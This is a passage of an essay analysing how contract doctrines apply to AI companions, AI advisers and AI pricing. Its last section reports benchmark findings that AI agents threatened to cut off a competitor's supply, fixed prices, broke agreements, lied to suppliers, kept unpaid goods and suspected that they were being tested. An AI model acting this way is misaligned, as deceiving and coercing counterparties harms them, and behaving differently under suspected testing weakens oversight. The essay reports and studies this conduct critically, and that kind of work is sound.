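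Harrison objects on practical grounds that the wrongdoer only has to give back what it took, and only to the victims who sue. Suppose a companion app improperly obtains £200 from each of 10,000 users. If 3% of them recover their money, the company refunds £60,000 and keeps £1.94 million. He would therefore allow punitive damages.

The two views would give different results if the company had done nothing wrong. For example, a lonely user might spend £4,000 on virtual gifts for an AI companion that never prompted the user to buy any. If impaired judgement is enough, the user could recover the money by showing that they were too dependent to choose freely, and the company's good behaviour would be no defence. If undue influence requires wrongdoing by the company, the user would also have to show that the company took unfair advantage, and a court would have to decide what the company knew.

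The impaired-judgement view fits *Allcard* better, since Miss Skinner seems to have behaved honestly. A company with millions of customers cannot examine each one's state of mind, but under this view it would rarely have to justify an ordinary sale, because such a sale doesn't call for an explanation. It could also cap spending on virtual gifts, which would prevent most of the worst cases.

### Trusting a product

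None of these cases involved a machine. People trust a calculator to be accurate, but they don't expect it to put their interests first. Lord Nicholls was concerned with people who trust somebody to look after their affairs. An AI adviser that has details of a user's salary, debts and plans, and recommends what to do about them, invites that kind of trust. The user's contract is with the company that runs the adviser, so a court would probably ask whether the user in effect trusted the company. The question of when a company is legally responsible for what its AI does is separate.

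The company might reply that its terms of service told users not to rely on the advice. Those terms would be relevant evidence, but the question in *Etridge* is whether the claimant actually placed trust in the other party. Marketing is also relevant evidence. The company behind Replika, a companion app, has described it as "The AI companion who cares", and a company that advertises this way should expect users to believe it.

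Undue influence doesn't require trust. Lord Nicholls said that dependence or vulnerability on one side, and domination or control on the other, can also be enough. Someone might know that an AI companion is a commercial product and still find it very hard to refuse its requests.

The user must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation, which can depend on who gains from it. Suppose an AI adviser persuades a retired teacher with £200,000 in savings to move £150,000 into a fund that charges 2% a year, when similar funds charge 0.2%. The teacher would pay an extra £2,700 a year. If the adviser's owner also runs the fund, a court would want to know why the teacher chose it.

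The table applies the presumption to this case and some variations.

| Transaction | Trust or ascendancy | Does it call for an explanation? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long-term user pays a companion app £10 a month | Yes | No | The user must prove undue influence directly |
| The teacher moves £150,000 into the owner's fund after two years of advice | Yes | Yes | The company must show that the teacher chose freely |
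| The teacher makes the same investment after one short chat | Probably not | Yes | The teacher must prove undue influence directly |
| After two years of advice, the teacher moves the money into an unrelated fund that pays the adviser's owner nothing | Yes | Perhaps | A claim against the fund is difficult unless the fund had reason to suspect undue influence |

The last row resembles the bank cases. Because the banks held the mortgages but the influence came from the husbands, the wives had to show that the banks were on notice of a problem. English courts are still deciding cases in this area. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), a barrister's guide to the cases, includes a Supreme Court decision from June 2025, *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*.

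Where the burden does shift, it could help AI users a great deal, because the company, unlike the teacher, can see how it trained the adviser and whether its instructions favoured the owner's fund. The company could rebut the presumption by producing a conversation in which the adviser disclosed the owner's interest, listed cheaper funds and suggested getting a second opinion. If it produces nothing, it is in much the same position as the father in *Bainbrigge*.

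### What happens when users say goodbye

Experiments can show how strongly AI systems influence people, though most have not measured agreement to a contract. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges, then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, neediness or a hint that the user would miss something.

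| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to about 31%. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but they were simulated goodbyes sent to real apps. In three sets of conversations with human users, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a goodbye, so most conversations would have given the apps no farewell to exploit.

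The researchers then tried five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a specially built companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a neutral reply stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say "one more thing", people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the difference in time here was only 82 seconds.

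Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, while guilt and enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person had replied at least once, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. People stayed for only 42 seconds after a plea beginning "I exist solely for you".

These results are weak evidence about trust, because the participants had only just met the chatbot. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. That suggests the tactic works on strangers, but it doesn't show what a companion chatbot could get from someone who has confided in it for a year. The researchers also never asked anyone to buy or sign anything.

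Some users show signs of deeper attachment. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which Replika users reported something like grief after the company removed erotic role-play from the app. A user in that state might pay a lot to get the old companion back, and a court would have good reason to ask whether they had chosen freely.

A final experiment suggests that complaints would not reveal the most effective tactics. The researchers showed 1,137 people a single exchange and asked what they thought of the company. Messages that were needy or described physical restraint made people more inclined to quit the app and to hold the company liable. The "one more thing" message, which had kept people talking the longest, had neither effect.

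### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

If using a chatbot for a long time made people yield to it, we might expect it to change their opinions gradually. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

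Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This is good evidence that, at least on politics, ordinary chatbot use doesn't make people easy to steer without their noticing. But the covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up naturally, so some users may have seen very little of its persuasion. Political opinions may also be harder to shift than a choice between two pension funds, where many people have no view and want to be told what to do.

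The effects of open persuasion seem to fade quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but by only 1.9 points when researchers contacted people again. In another experiment, people were asked to give to charity, and about four and a half months later the AI's effect on a new donation decision was too small to detect.

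This is less reassuring for contracts than for politics. A voter whose opinion drifts back has lost little, but the teacher is still in the fund after the adviser's arguments have stopped being persuasive. Because persuasion can fade, a simple protection may be to make people wait before they commit to anything large. The High Court of Australia listed time for careful reflection among the factors that matter for agreements like Ms Thorne's.

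Disclosing the system's purpose may also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy questions, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by an estimated 2 points or more on every question. An adviser could tell the teacher that its owner earns money from the fund. But Mr Kennedy had been open about what he wanted, so disclosure is unlikely to help somebody who already feels unable to refuse.

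### Is advice from a second AI independent?

Suppose the teacher asks another AI system about the fund before investing and is told that the fees are high. If the teacher invests anyway, the company will argue that this was independent advice. That might be right if the second system has the relevant facts and is run by a different company that earns nothing from the sale. The system could then do much of what a solicitor does. Estates Gazette's summary of the ruling in *Etridge* explains that a solicitor's normal task is to try to ensure the client understands the transaction. The solicitor doesn't have to approve of it or confirm that nobody is exerting undue influence.

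A second assistant from the same company would not be usefully independent, even under another brand name. Assistants from different companies may also run on the same model and so might make the same mistake. This is less serious than a shared financial interest, but it makes their agreement less informative. A similar problem arises if the first adviser consults the second and reports back, because the teacher then has only the first adviser's word for what the second concluded.

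How the teacher asks also matters, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Someone who writes "my adviser has found me a great fund, is it a good idea?" may get a more favourable answer than someone who pastes in the fee schedule and asks what is wrong with it. A person who wants to go ahead can also keep asking different assistants until one approves.

For companion AIs, the bigger difficulty is freeing the user from the AI's influence. An accredited specialist gave Ms Thorne accurate and emphatic advice, but it didn't free her. Mr Kennedy rang during her meeting about the second agreement to ask how much longer she would be. A companion app that sends messages while its user is talking to a debt counsellor would act similarly, and one that discouraged its user from consulting others would resemble Miss Skinner's sisterhood. A warning from a second AI might be enough for the teacher,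 who wants a good pension, but make no difference to someone who is afraid of losing the companion.

### Protecting users without treating them as incapable

Undue influence applies only after a user has agreed to something. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for how human-like AI systems should behave before that point. It rejects the common approach of listing vulnerable groups, such as children or people with a psychiatric diagnosis, and restricting what those people can do. No list can be complete, and someone who is robust now may become vulnerable after a divorce. Labels also stigmatise people and give others an excuse to override their wishes.

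One proposal would have AI systems respond to vulnerable situations, sorted into physical, emotional, cognitive, autonomy and relational. The last two are closest to undue influence. In an autonomy situation, somebody else may end up making the user's decisions, perhaps because the system presents one option as the caring one. In a relational situation, the user's emotional state has come to depend on how the system responds. Under the proposed rules, a system would keep alternatives visible, avoid claiming a unique bond with the user and not penalise anyone for leaving. Belonging to a group such as minors would raise the starting level of protection but would not settle how the system should respond.

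One could object that this still treats competent adults as incapable. Xu and colleagues write that people usually don't notice themselves becoming dependent, and that a system should never treat a user's agreement as authorisation. Taken literally, that rule would leave a sensible adult who enjoys a companion app unable to prove that they mean what they say. Courts have had to correct the same mistake in the old presumption about fiancées, which assumed that a woman in love could not manage her own property.

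Under the proposal's safeguards, a system should infer no more than it needs to, let its assessment expire when the situation changes, and allow the user to dispute it. Xu and colleagues concede that current systems can't reliably do all this. A company that detects attachment to protect users could use the same signals to decide when to sell to them.

Undue influence is less paternalistic in one respect, because it only makes the contract voidable. The teacher can keep the fund and the lonely user can keep sending gifts, and nobody else can cancel either transaction for being a bad choice. Even so, companies that fear claims might refuse to sell to anyone who seems attached, and capable adults would lose choices they wanted. A waiting period before large payments would restrict those adults much less, without requiring anyone to decide who is vulnerable.

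## Unconscionable bargains

A person may need something so badly, or understand a contract so poorly, that they accept terms most people would refuse, even though no one has threatened them or abused their trust. Courts can sometimes help them through the doctrine of unconscionability, but the law differs between countries on how bad the terms must be and whether the other side must also have behaved badly.

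### Mrs Williams's stereo

The best-known American case is *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Between 1957 and 1962 Mrs Williams bought about $1,800 worth of household goods from the store on credit and paid back about $1,400. She still owed $164 when she bought a stereo for $514.95. The store knew that she was raising seven children on $218 a month from the government. She soon fell behind on her payments, and the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

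The seller relied on a clause that spread each payment across all the buyer's purchases. Suppose a customer owes $10 on a bed, buys a $90 radio and then pays $50. Under a clause like this, $5 goes towards the bed and $45 towards the radio, so the customer still owes $5 on the bed and could lose both. If the payment had gone to the oldest debt first, the customer would own the bed.

The lower court condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no power to help. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that courts may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. It described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Mrs Williams's contract fitted that description. The dissenting judge thought she had known exactly where she stood. He also warned that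 people on benefits may need credit, and that stores willing to take the risk of lending to them set their prices accordingly.

By then Congress had enacted section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code for the District of Columbia, but too late for Mrs Williams's contracts. The Code is a model law that American states have widely adopted, and New York's statutes include the same section (New York State Senate, *Unconscionable Contract or Clause*, 2014). The section allows a court to refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, remove the offending clause or limit its effect, but it doesn't define "unconscionable". According to the official comment, which the D.C. Council (1963) publishes with its version, the aim is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to reallocate risks because one side had more bargaining power.

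Arthur Leff (1967), in *Unconscionability and the Code*, complained that the section didn't make clear whether it was about how people make contracts or what the contracts contain. He called faults in the bargaining, such as hidden terms, "procedural unconscionability", and faults in the terms themselves "substantive unconscionability". American courts still use both names. In California, more of one can make up for less of the other, although *Sliding Scales of Justice*, a California Law Review note, reports that courts there have generally wanted significant substantive unfairness.

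Leff agreed that the bargaining in Mrs Williams's case was bad. Even if other stores existed, her real market was limited to those she could be expected to know about or dare to use. But he couldn't see what was wrong with the terms. Of the 37 jurisdictions that regulated instalment sales, only one banned clauses like the store's, and neighbouring Maryland expressly allowed them. He objected that a rule against selling luxuries to someone so poor would treat poor people as a class who can't look after themselves. English judges had once protected sailors in this way, as "a race of men, loose and unthinking", and Leff wondered how many sailors could then get credit at a reasonable price.

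He also thought the word "unconscionable" described a judge's feelings about a deal and discouraged the judge from examining it. In *MacIver*, a New Hampshire case, the court refused to enforce a credit sale because the price seemed too high. It excluded the salesman's commission from the value of the goods and never worked out the interest rate. Leff calculated the rate at about 18% a year, in line with what many statutes then permitted. A judge who thinks an AI company's price is unconscionable should be able to say what the service cost to provide and what a fair price would have been.

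### Australia and England

Australian law puts more weight on what the stronger party knew. In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), an elderly Italian couple with limited English mortgaged their property to guarantee the debts of their son's building company. The son had wrongly told them that they were risking no more than $50,000. The bank knew the company was in serious trouble and had been choosing which of the company's cheques to pay to make the company look solvent, but it told the parents none of this. The High Court set the guarantee aside.

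Under *Amadio*, a claimant must have had a special disadvantage that seriously affected their ability to judge their own interests. The other party must have known enough about the disadvantage that it was unfair to accept the claimant's agreement. If the claimant proves both, the stronger party can keep the contract only by showing that it was fair, just and reasonable. In 2013 the High Court rejected a claim by a gambler who had lost millions at a Melbourne casino. It said that a claimant normally has to prove actual knowledge or wilful ignorance, so it wasn't enough that the casino ought to have known.

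A pressing need may not count as a special disadvantage. In another Australian case from 2003, a couple who ran a fish and chip shop wanted to sell it because their daughter was seriously ill, but no one would buy it without a new lease. The landlord agreed to a new lease only if they dropped their legal claims against it. The High Court upheld the deal because the couple understood their choice and had no right to a new lease. A business that gives up a refund claim to renew an AI service it needs to survive would have the same difficulty proving a special disadvantage.

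English courts are stricter still. The claimant must show that the other party exploited a serious disadvantage in a morally culpable way, and that the terms were oppressive and not merely hard. In 1981 Burmah Oil tried to undo a sale of BP shares to the Bank of England, made when Burmah was close to collapse. The Bank had profited from the shares, but Burmah lost because it had taken expert advice throughout and couldn't have got a better price elsewhere. Lord Denning suggested in the 1970s that a general principle of inequality of bargaining power lay behind the rule on unconscionable bargains and several others, but the House of Lords rejected the idea in 1985.

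### A contract accepted on an app

Canada has gone furthest towards helping the weaker party. David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020), a summary by the court's staff, he had to click to accept a long standard contract before he could start, and couldn't negotiate any of it. One clause required every dispute to go to mediation and then arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting that process cost US$14,500, most of what he earned in a year, not including lawyers' fees.

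In 2017 Heller began a class action claiming that Uber had broken Ontario's employment standards law. Uber asked the court to halt the case because of the arbitration clause. The first judge agreed, the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and Uber appealed.

In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada first had to decide whether it could rule on the arbitration clause, since arbitrators normally decide whether they have authority over a dispute. But Heller would have had to pay the US$14,500 fee before an arbitrator would hear his challenge to the clause. The majority held that a court may step in when there is a real prospect that nobody will otherwise resolve the challenge.

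Seven of the nine judges then held that the clause was unconscionable. Their test has two parts:

- inequality of bargaining power, which exists when one party can't adequately protect its interests while making the contract;
- an improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly advantages the stronger party or unduly disadvantages the weaker one.

Heller satisfied the first part because he couldn't negotiate, was far less sophisticated than Uber, and couldn't have been expected to realise that the clause would require him to pay US$14,500 to bring any claim. He satisfied the second because the fee was out of proportion to any award he could foreseeably have won. He did not have to prove that Uber had knowingly exploited him, or that the clause was grossly unfair.

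Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but only because it denied Heller access to justice. He thought the majority had vastly expanded unconscionability without explaining how to apply it. Justice Côté dissented and would have held Heller to the agreement on condition that Uber advanced the money to start the arbitration. That would have solved Heller's immediate problem, but other drivers might each have had to go to court for the same help.

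A Harvard Law Review comment, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), calls the result predictable given the cost of arbitration. The reasoning could matter more than the result because it applies well beyond arbitration. Girgis (2020), in *The Expansion of Unconscionability*, describes standard contracts as dense, too long to read in the time available, and impossible to negotiate. Most people who use an AI service accept terms like that, so many of them could probably establish inequality of bargaining power. Their claims would then depend almost entirely on whether the bargain was improvident, which is the question where Brown's complaint about lack of guidance is strongest.

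The test does give sensible answers about some standard terms. An ordinary subscription at the usual price isn't improvident, even if the customer never read the contract. But an AI company's contract might let it suspend every service on an account after one missed payment, including services already paid for. That clause would work much like the furniture store's, and a Canadian court could strike it out even if the company had copied it from a template without thinking about it.

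### Should fine print count as duress?

American consumers find it harder to challenge arbitration clauses. In *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode a California rule that made many bans on class actions unconscionable. The Act still allows general contract defences, including duress, and three writers have proposed widening duress to cover standard terms.

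In *Boilerplate* (2013), Margaret Jane Radin would focus economic duress on exploitation, which might let people escape non-negotiable terms they had to accept to get a necessity of life. In *Contract After Concepcion*, Dawson (2014) would find no valid contract where people must either accept compulsory arbitration or give up something that a reasonable person would consider necessary for modern life. He argues that competition doesn't solve the problem because rival suppliers often use the same clause. All the leading American cable companies he checked required individual arbitration, though some let new customers opt out within 30 days.

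Kim (2014), in *Situational Duress and the Aberrance of Electronic Contracts*, makes a narrower proposal. Her defence would apply if a company used an electronic contract to block a consumer's access to a product or service in which the consumer already had a "vested interest", and the consumer accepted only after trying to refuse. One of her examples is a person whose content is already stored on a company's servers when the company introduces new terms.

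Feldman (2015), in *Pre-Dispute Arbitration Agreements, Freedom Of Contract, And The Economic Duress Defense*, replies that all three proposals draw unworkable lines between coercion and ordinary selling. He argues that proposing a contract is not a wrongful threat, and that the seller did not cause the customer's need for the product. He fears that dissatisfied customers could undo many cable, phone and insurance contracts, hurting sellers with thin margins. Courts currently accept duress only rarely. He cites a survey in which state courts discussed duress in 88 published cases from 1996 to 2003 and ruled for the person claiming it in nine. He also argues that federal law would override the proposals because they single out arbitration.

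Feldman's argument about Dawson's test is persuasive, because judges would disagree about whether cable television, one of Dawson's own examples, is necessary for modern life. They would disagree even more about an AI assistant, which one person needs for work and another uses to plan holidays.

His reply to Kim is weaker. Her three conditions don't mention arbitration, and they apply when a company withholds something the consumer already has an interest in. Withholding it is much closer to a conventional threat. Oddly, her proposal would make the new contract void rather than voidable, so a user who liked the new terms on balance couldn't keep them.

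### When both sides gain

A contract can also be unfair because of its price alone. *Uber v. Heller and Unconscionability* (2020), a blog post, describes the case of the *Port Caledonia*, a ship that was drifting towards another vessel. The master of a tug offered help at "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master protested but agreed, and a court later cut the fee by 80%.

Both sides were better off with the £1,000 deal than with no deal, since the tug earned a large fee and the ship avoided a collision. Alan Wertheimer called this kind of case mutually advantageous exploitation, in which one person takes unfair advantage of another and still leaves them better off. If the tug had no duty to help, its master could permissibly have sailed past, which would have been worse for both sides. It seems strange that the master may do that but may not make a deal that both sides prefer. Matt Zwolinski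 has used similar reasoning to defend sellers who raise their prices after a disaster, arguing that they do more for the victims than people who sell them nothing.

Joe Horton describes a case in which an act is wrong even though it is better than a permissible alternative. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, or you can lose your arms saving one child or both. You may refuse to make the sacrifice, but if you make it, it would be wrong to save only one. The tug's master might similarly be free to sail past but obliged to charge a fair price if he helps. However, saving the second child requires no further sacrifice from you, while charging a fair price would cost the tug £800.

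It may be better to question whether the seller is free to refuse. A tug that tows every other ship for £200 would need a good reason to abandon this one, and the desperation of the ship's master isn't one. This reply doesn't cover a passing ship that never sells rescues. Wertheimer's own standard of fairness is more useful for such cases. He compared the price with what a competitive market would produce, where nobody could profit from the other side's special vulnerability.

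A court can also reduce the fee without holding that the tug should have sailed past, because it only has to decide how much the tug may collect. It should still consider whether lower fees would discourage future rescues, but £200 was presumably enough to make the trip worthwhile.

### A price of 190

Suppose a small business loses its records the night before a tax deadline. Restoring them costs an AI service 10, and it normally charges 20. Getting the records back tonight is worth 200 to the owner. The system infers this from the owner's messages and quotes 190, which the owner pays.

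The deal creates a gain of 190, of which the company takes 180 and the owner 10. It still isn't duress, because the company applies no illegitimate pressure. Like the supplier who asked five times the usual price for a machine part, the company didn't cause the emergency. Its quote is an offer, not a threat, unless it was obliged to charge the owner its usual price.

Unconscionability allows a court to consider the owner's weakness and the price together. The likely results below are inferences from the tests.

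| Law | What the owner must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A special disadvantage that the company knew of and exploited | Doubtful, because the owner understood the choice |
| Canada | Inability to protect their own interests, and an improvident price | The best chance of success |
| England | A serious disadvantage, culpable exploitation and oppressive terms | Probably fails |
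| United States | No meaningful choice, and terms that unreasonably favour the company | Possible, but courts vary |

In Australia the owner would also have to show that the company knew what its software had inferred, which is a separate problem.

The owner's outcome depends on the remedy. If a court cancelled the deal before the service restored anything, the owner would lose the 10 they stood to gain. Once the records are back, the court could undo the contract and make the owner pay what the work was reasonably worth. If that was 20, the company would return 170. An 80% cut, as in the tug case, would reduce the price to 38 and still leave the company a profit of 28. Section 2-302 lets an American court limit an unconscionable term, but it was written for sales of goods, so a court might have to apply it to software by analogy.

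A court would need to avoid the mistake Leff found in *MacIver*. Suppose emergency recoveries require on-call engineers who cost 1,700 a month, and only ten customers a month need them. Each emergency then costs 180, and a price of 190 leaves a profit of 10. The usual price of 20 would be a poor comparison because it is for a different service.

### A different price for each user

An AI system that can estimate what each person would pay can set prices to match, even when there is no emergency. The table compares a single price of 20 with individual prices for three customers of a service that costs 10 to supply.

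| Worth to the customer | Customer's gain at 20 | Individual price | Customer's gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 (doesn't buy) | 14 | 1 |
| 30 | 10 | 28 | 2 |
| 200 | 180 | 190 | 10 |
| All three | 190 | | 13 |

Individual prices bring in the first customer, who couldn't afford the service before. They also raise the total gain from 210 to 215. But the company's profit rises from 20 to 202, while the customers' combined gain falls from 190 to 13.

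The company takes 90% of the gain from the second customer and about 95% from the third, yet few people would call the price of 28 unconscionable, since the second customer can refuse without losing much. Taking most of the gain therefore can't be enough to make a bargain unconscionable. It also matters why someone would pay so much. A wealthy firm might value the service at 200 because it expects a large profit from it, and charging that firm 190 exploits no weakness. A system that raises the price whenever a user sounds frightened is much more troubling than one that gives discounts to students.

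Personalised prices can leave many customers paying less. In a 2023 study based on pricing experiments at an online recruitment company, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the most profitable single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less than that single price, although customers as a group would be worse off.

More recent evidence shows that companies have the tools to do this, but not how often they use them on people in trouble. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings that pricing tools sold to retailers could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative described a test in which more than 400 volunteers checked the same groceries on the delivery app Instacart at the same time.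 About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others. Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random without using personal data, and it ended its price tests later that month.

Shoppers in a test like that can't tell they are paying more, because each sees only one price. The people represented by Anthropic's weaker model in *Project Deal* also got worse prices without noticing. Lombardi (2026), in *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts*, argues that clicking "agree" is poor evidence of informed consent when an undisclosed algorithm has set the important terms. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The business owner would learn from such a notice that the 190 was personalised, but not that other customers paid 20,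 which is the fact the owner would most need in court.

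## What AI systems have done with leverage over others

In a simulation reported in April 2026, an AI agent made a competitor depend on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply. The agent had created the weakness it used, whereas the company that charged 190 to restore a business's records took advantage of an emergency it hadn't caused.

### A competitor turned into a customer

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In a multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, so they can trade or agree on prices as well as compete.

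Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, ran the arena with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released only to selected partners. It competed against two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the early version turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the competitor's supply to dictate its prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that a supplier hadn't billed it for. Neither older model did these things, although both had seemed more aggressive than earlier Claude models.

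This was a simulation, so no real business lost anything. The agents also read in their prompt that only the most profitable could continue operating after a year and that the others faced shutdown. A company wouldn't usually tell its purchasing software that, and the warning may have encouraged ruthless tactics. Andon Labs never got to test the final model. Anthropic expected it to behave at least modestly better because it had done better on other tests of character, but conceded that few of those tests involved long competitive games.

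Anthropic describes the threat in part of one sentence and does not quote it or say whether the competitor gave in. The description is good evidence that a model can come up with the strategy, but very little evidence of how often one would.

### Was the supply threat illegitimate?

If two real companies in England had done the same thing, the legal analysis would depend on their contract. If the supplier had promised six months of stock, cutting off supply would be a breach, and the case would resemble Atlas's threat to stop delivering Kafco's baskets. If the competitor bought one order at a time, the supplier could lawfully stop at any time, and a court would apply the majority's test in *Times Travel* and ask whether the supplier had behaved in a highly reprehensible way.

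The airline in *Times Travel* exploited an existing dependence, though it worsened the agency's position by cutting its ticket allocation. The vending agent created its competitor's dependence. Although that seems worse, a court applying the majority's test would ask how the agent did it. If the agent won the competitor's business with low prices, it did what every wholesaler tries to do. The answer would probably change if the agent had set a trap by promising that supplies were secure, and the competitor had dropped its other suppliers as a result. The shipowners in *The Cenk K* similarly gave their customer false assurances about a replacement vessel.

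A secret plan that involves no lies is a harder case. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, also planned to make a competitor dependent so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The model's reasoning described "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". A human manager with the same plan might never write it down, so an AI agent's logs could give a claimant unusually direct evidence of purpose. But many businesses try to make their customers dependent, and Lord Hodge would be unlikely to find the plan reprehensible on its own. Lord Burrows asked whether the threatener had deliberately created the other side's vulnerability, but his test was for demands to waive an existing claim, which the vending agent did not make.

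The competitor's best argument may be the demand itself. Competition law generally forbids rivals to fix prices, and in Britain an agreement to do so is generally void, so the competitor could probably ignore the pricing agreement without having to prove duress. If the competitor had also agreed to something lawful under the same threat, such as a larger order, a court that followed Lord Scarman in looking at what the threatener demanded might take into account that the main demand was illegal.

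The competitor would also need to show that it had no reasonable alternative. Suppose it sells 40 drinks a day at $2.00 and buys them from its rival for $0.90. Other suppliers charge $1.10 and need four days to deliver a first order. The rival demands that the competitor raise its price to $2.50, which would reduce its sales to 25 drinks a day.

| What happens | Competitor's profit over the next 100 days |
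|---|---|
| The rival keeps supplying and demands nothing | $4,400 |
| The competitor raises its price as demanded | $4,000 |
| The competitor refuses, has nothing to sell for four days, then uses another supplier | $3,456 |
| The competitor had used another supplier all along | $3,600 |

The competitor would probably give in, since refusing costs it $944 and complying costs $400. But $800 of the $944 is the loss of a discount that nobody had promised to continue. The other $144 comes from having relied on the rival, and four days' notice would have prevented it. Switching looks like a reasonable alternative on these figures.

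If switching took 60 days, refusing would leave the competitor with $1,440, which is $2,160 less than if it had never dealt with the rival. The harm from a created dependence therefore varies greatly with how long it takes to leave.

### What later models did

Andon Labs has tested many models since, and the results don't show steady improvement. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and that the company could find none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen in those models. Two weeks later, Fable 5 showed some of that behaviour again. In five arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did, though it had joined cartels in earlier games.

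Claude Opus 5, released in July, tried to use supply as leverage more gently. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a TechCrunch report, it moved into wholesale without being instructed to and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A competitor that refused could go on buying from its usual suppliers, so this was an offer, not a threat. It could have become a threat later, once a competitor had bought at the discount for six months and let its other accounts lapse. Losing the discount for refusing to follow Claude's prices would then leave the competitor worse off than it had come to expect. The early version of Mythos Preview seems to have reached that second stage. Either stage could be objectionable under competition law, which covers the prices customers end up paying as well as how the competitor came to agree.

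Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements in games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 waited a week to tell Kimi that it had abandoned one of their agreements, and during that week Kimi faced low prices from both competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that the model recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

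The three newest models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) did not collude. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But all three deceived their suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, but the supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price.

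A buyer is free to threaten to take its business elsewhere, just as Uncool is free to stay away from the nightclub. The lie made the second supplier think it had to cut its price to compete. The supplier's natural legal complaint would be misrepresentation, which can also make a contract voidable and doesn't require proof that the pressure was illegitimate. On this evidence, a business that deals with AI agents should worry at least as much about false claims as about threats.

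Models could succeed without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, made the most money in the single-player test, averaging $15,515. Fable 5 schemed and still finished behind both of its opponents. But GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for and won three of its four arena games, so owners can't rely on the market to make this behaviour unprofitable.

Some of the models also knew or suspected they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip refunds because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, November 2026), a Chinese news report, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the paper about the benchmark. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

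A model may behave worse than it would in a real shop if it thinks nobody real can be hurt, or better if it suspects a test. Petersson of Andon Labs argues, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established whether AI models can tell a benchmark from real business as reliably as people tell video games from life. Five days before Andon Labs published its findings on Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be right, because a year of competing for profit differs from the situations in Anthropic's standard audits.

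### Threats in a scheduling negotiation

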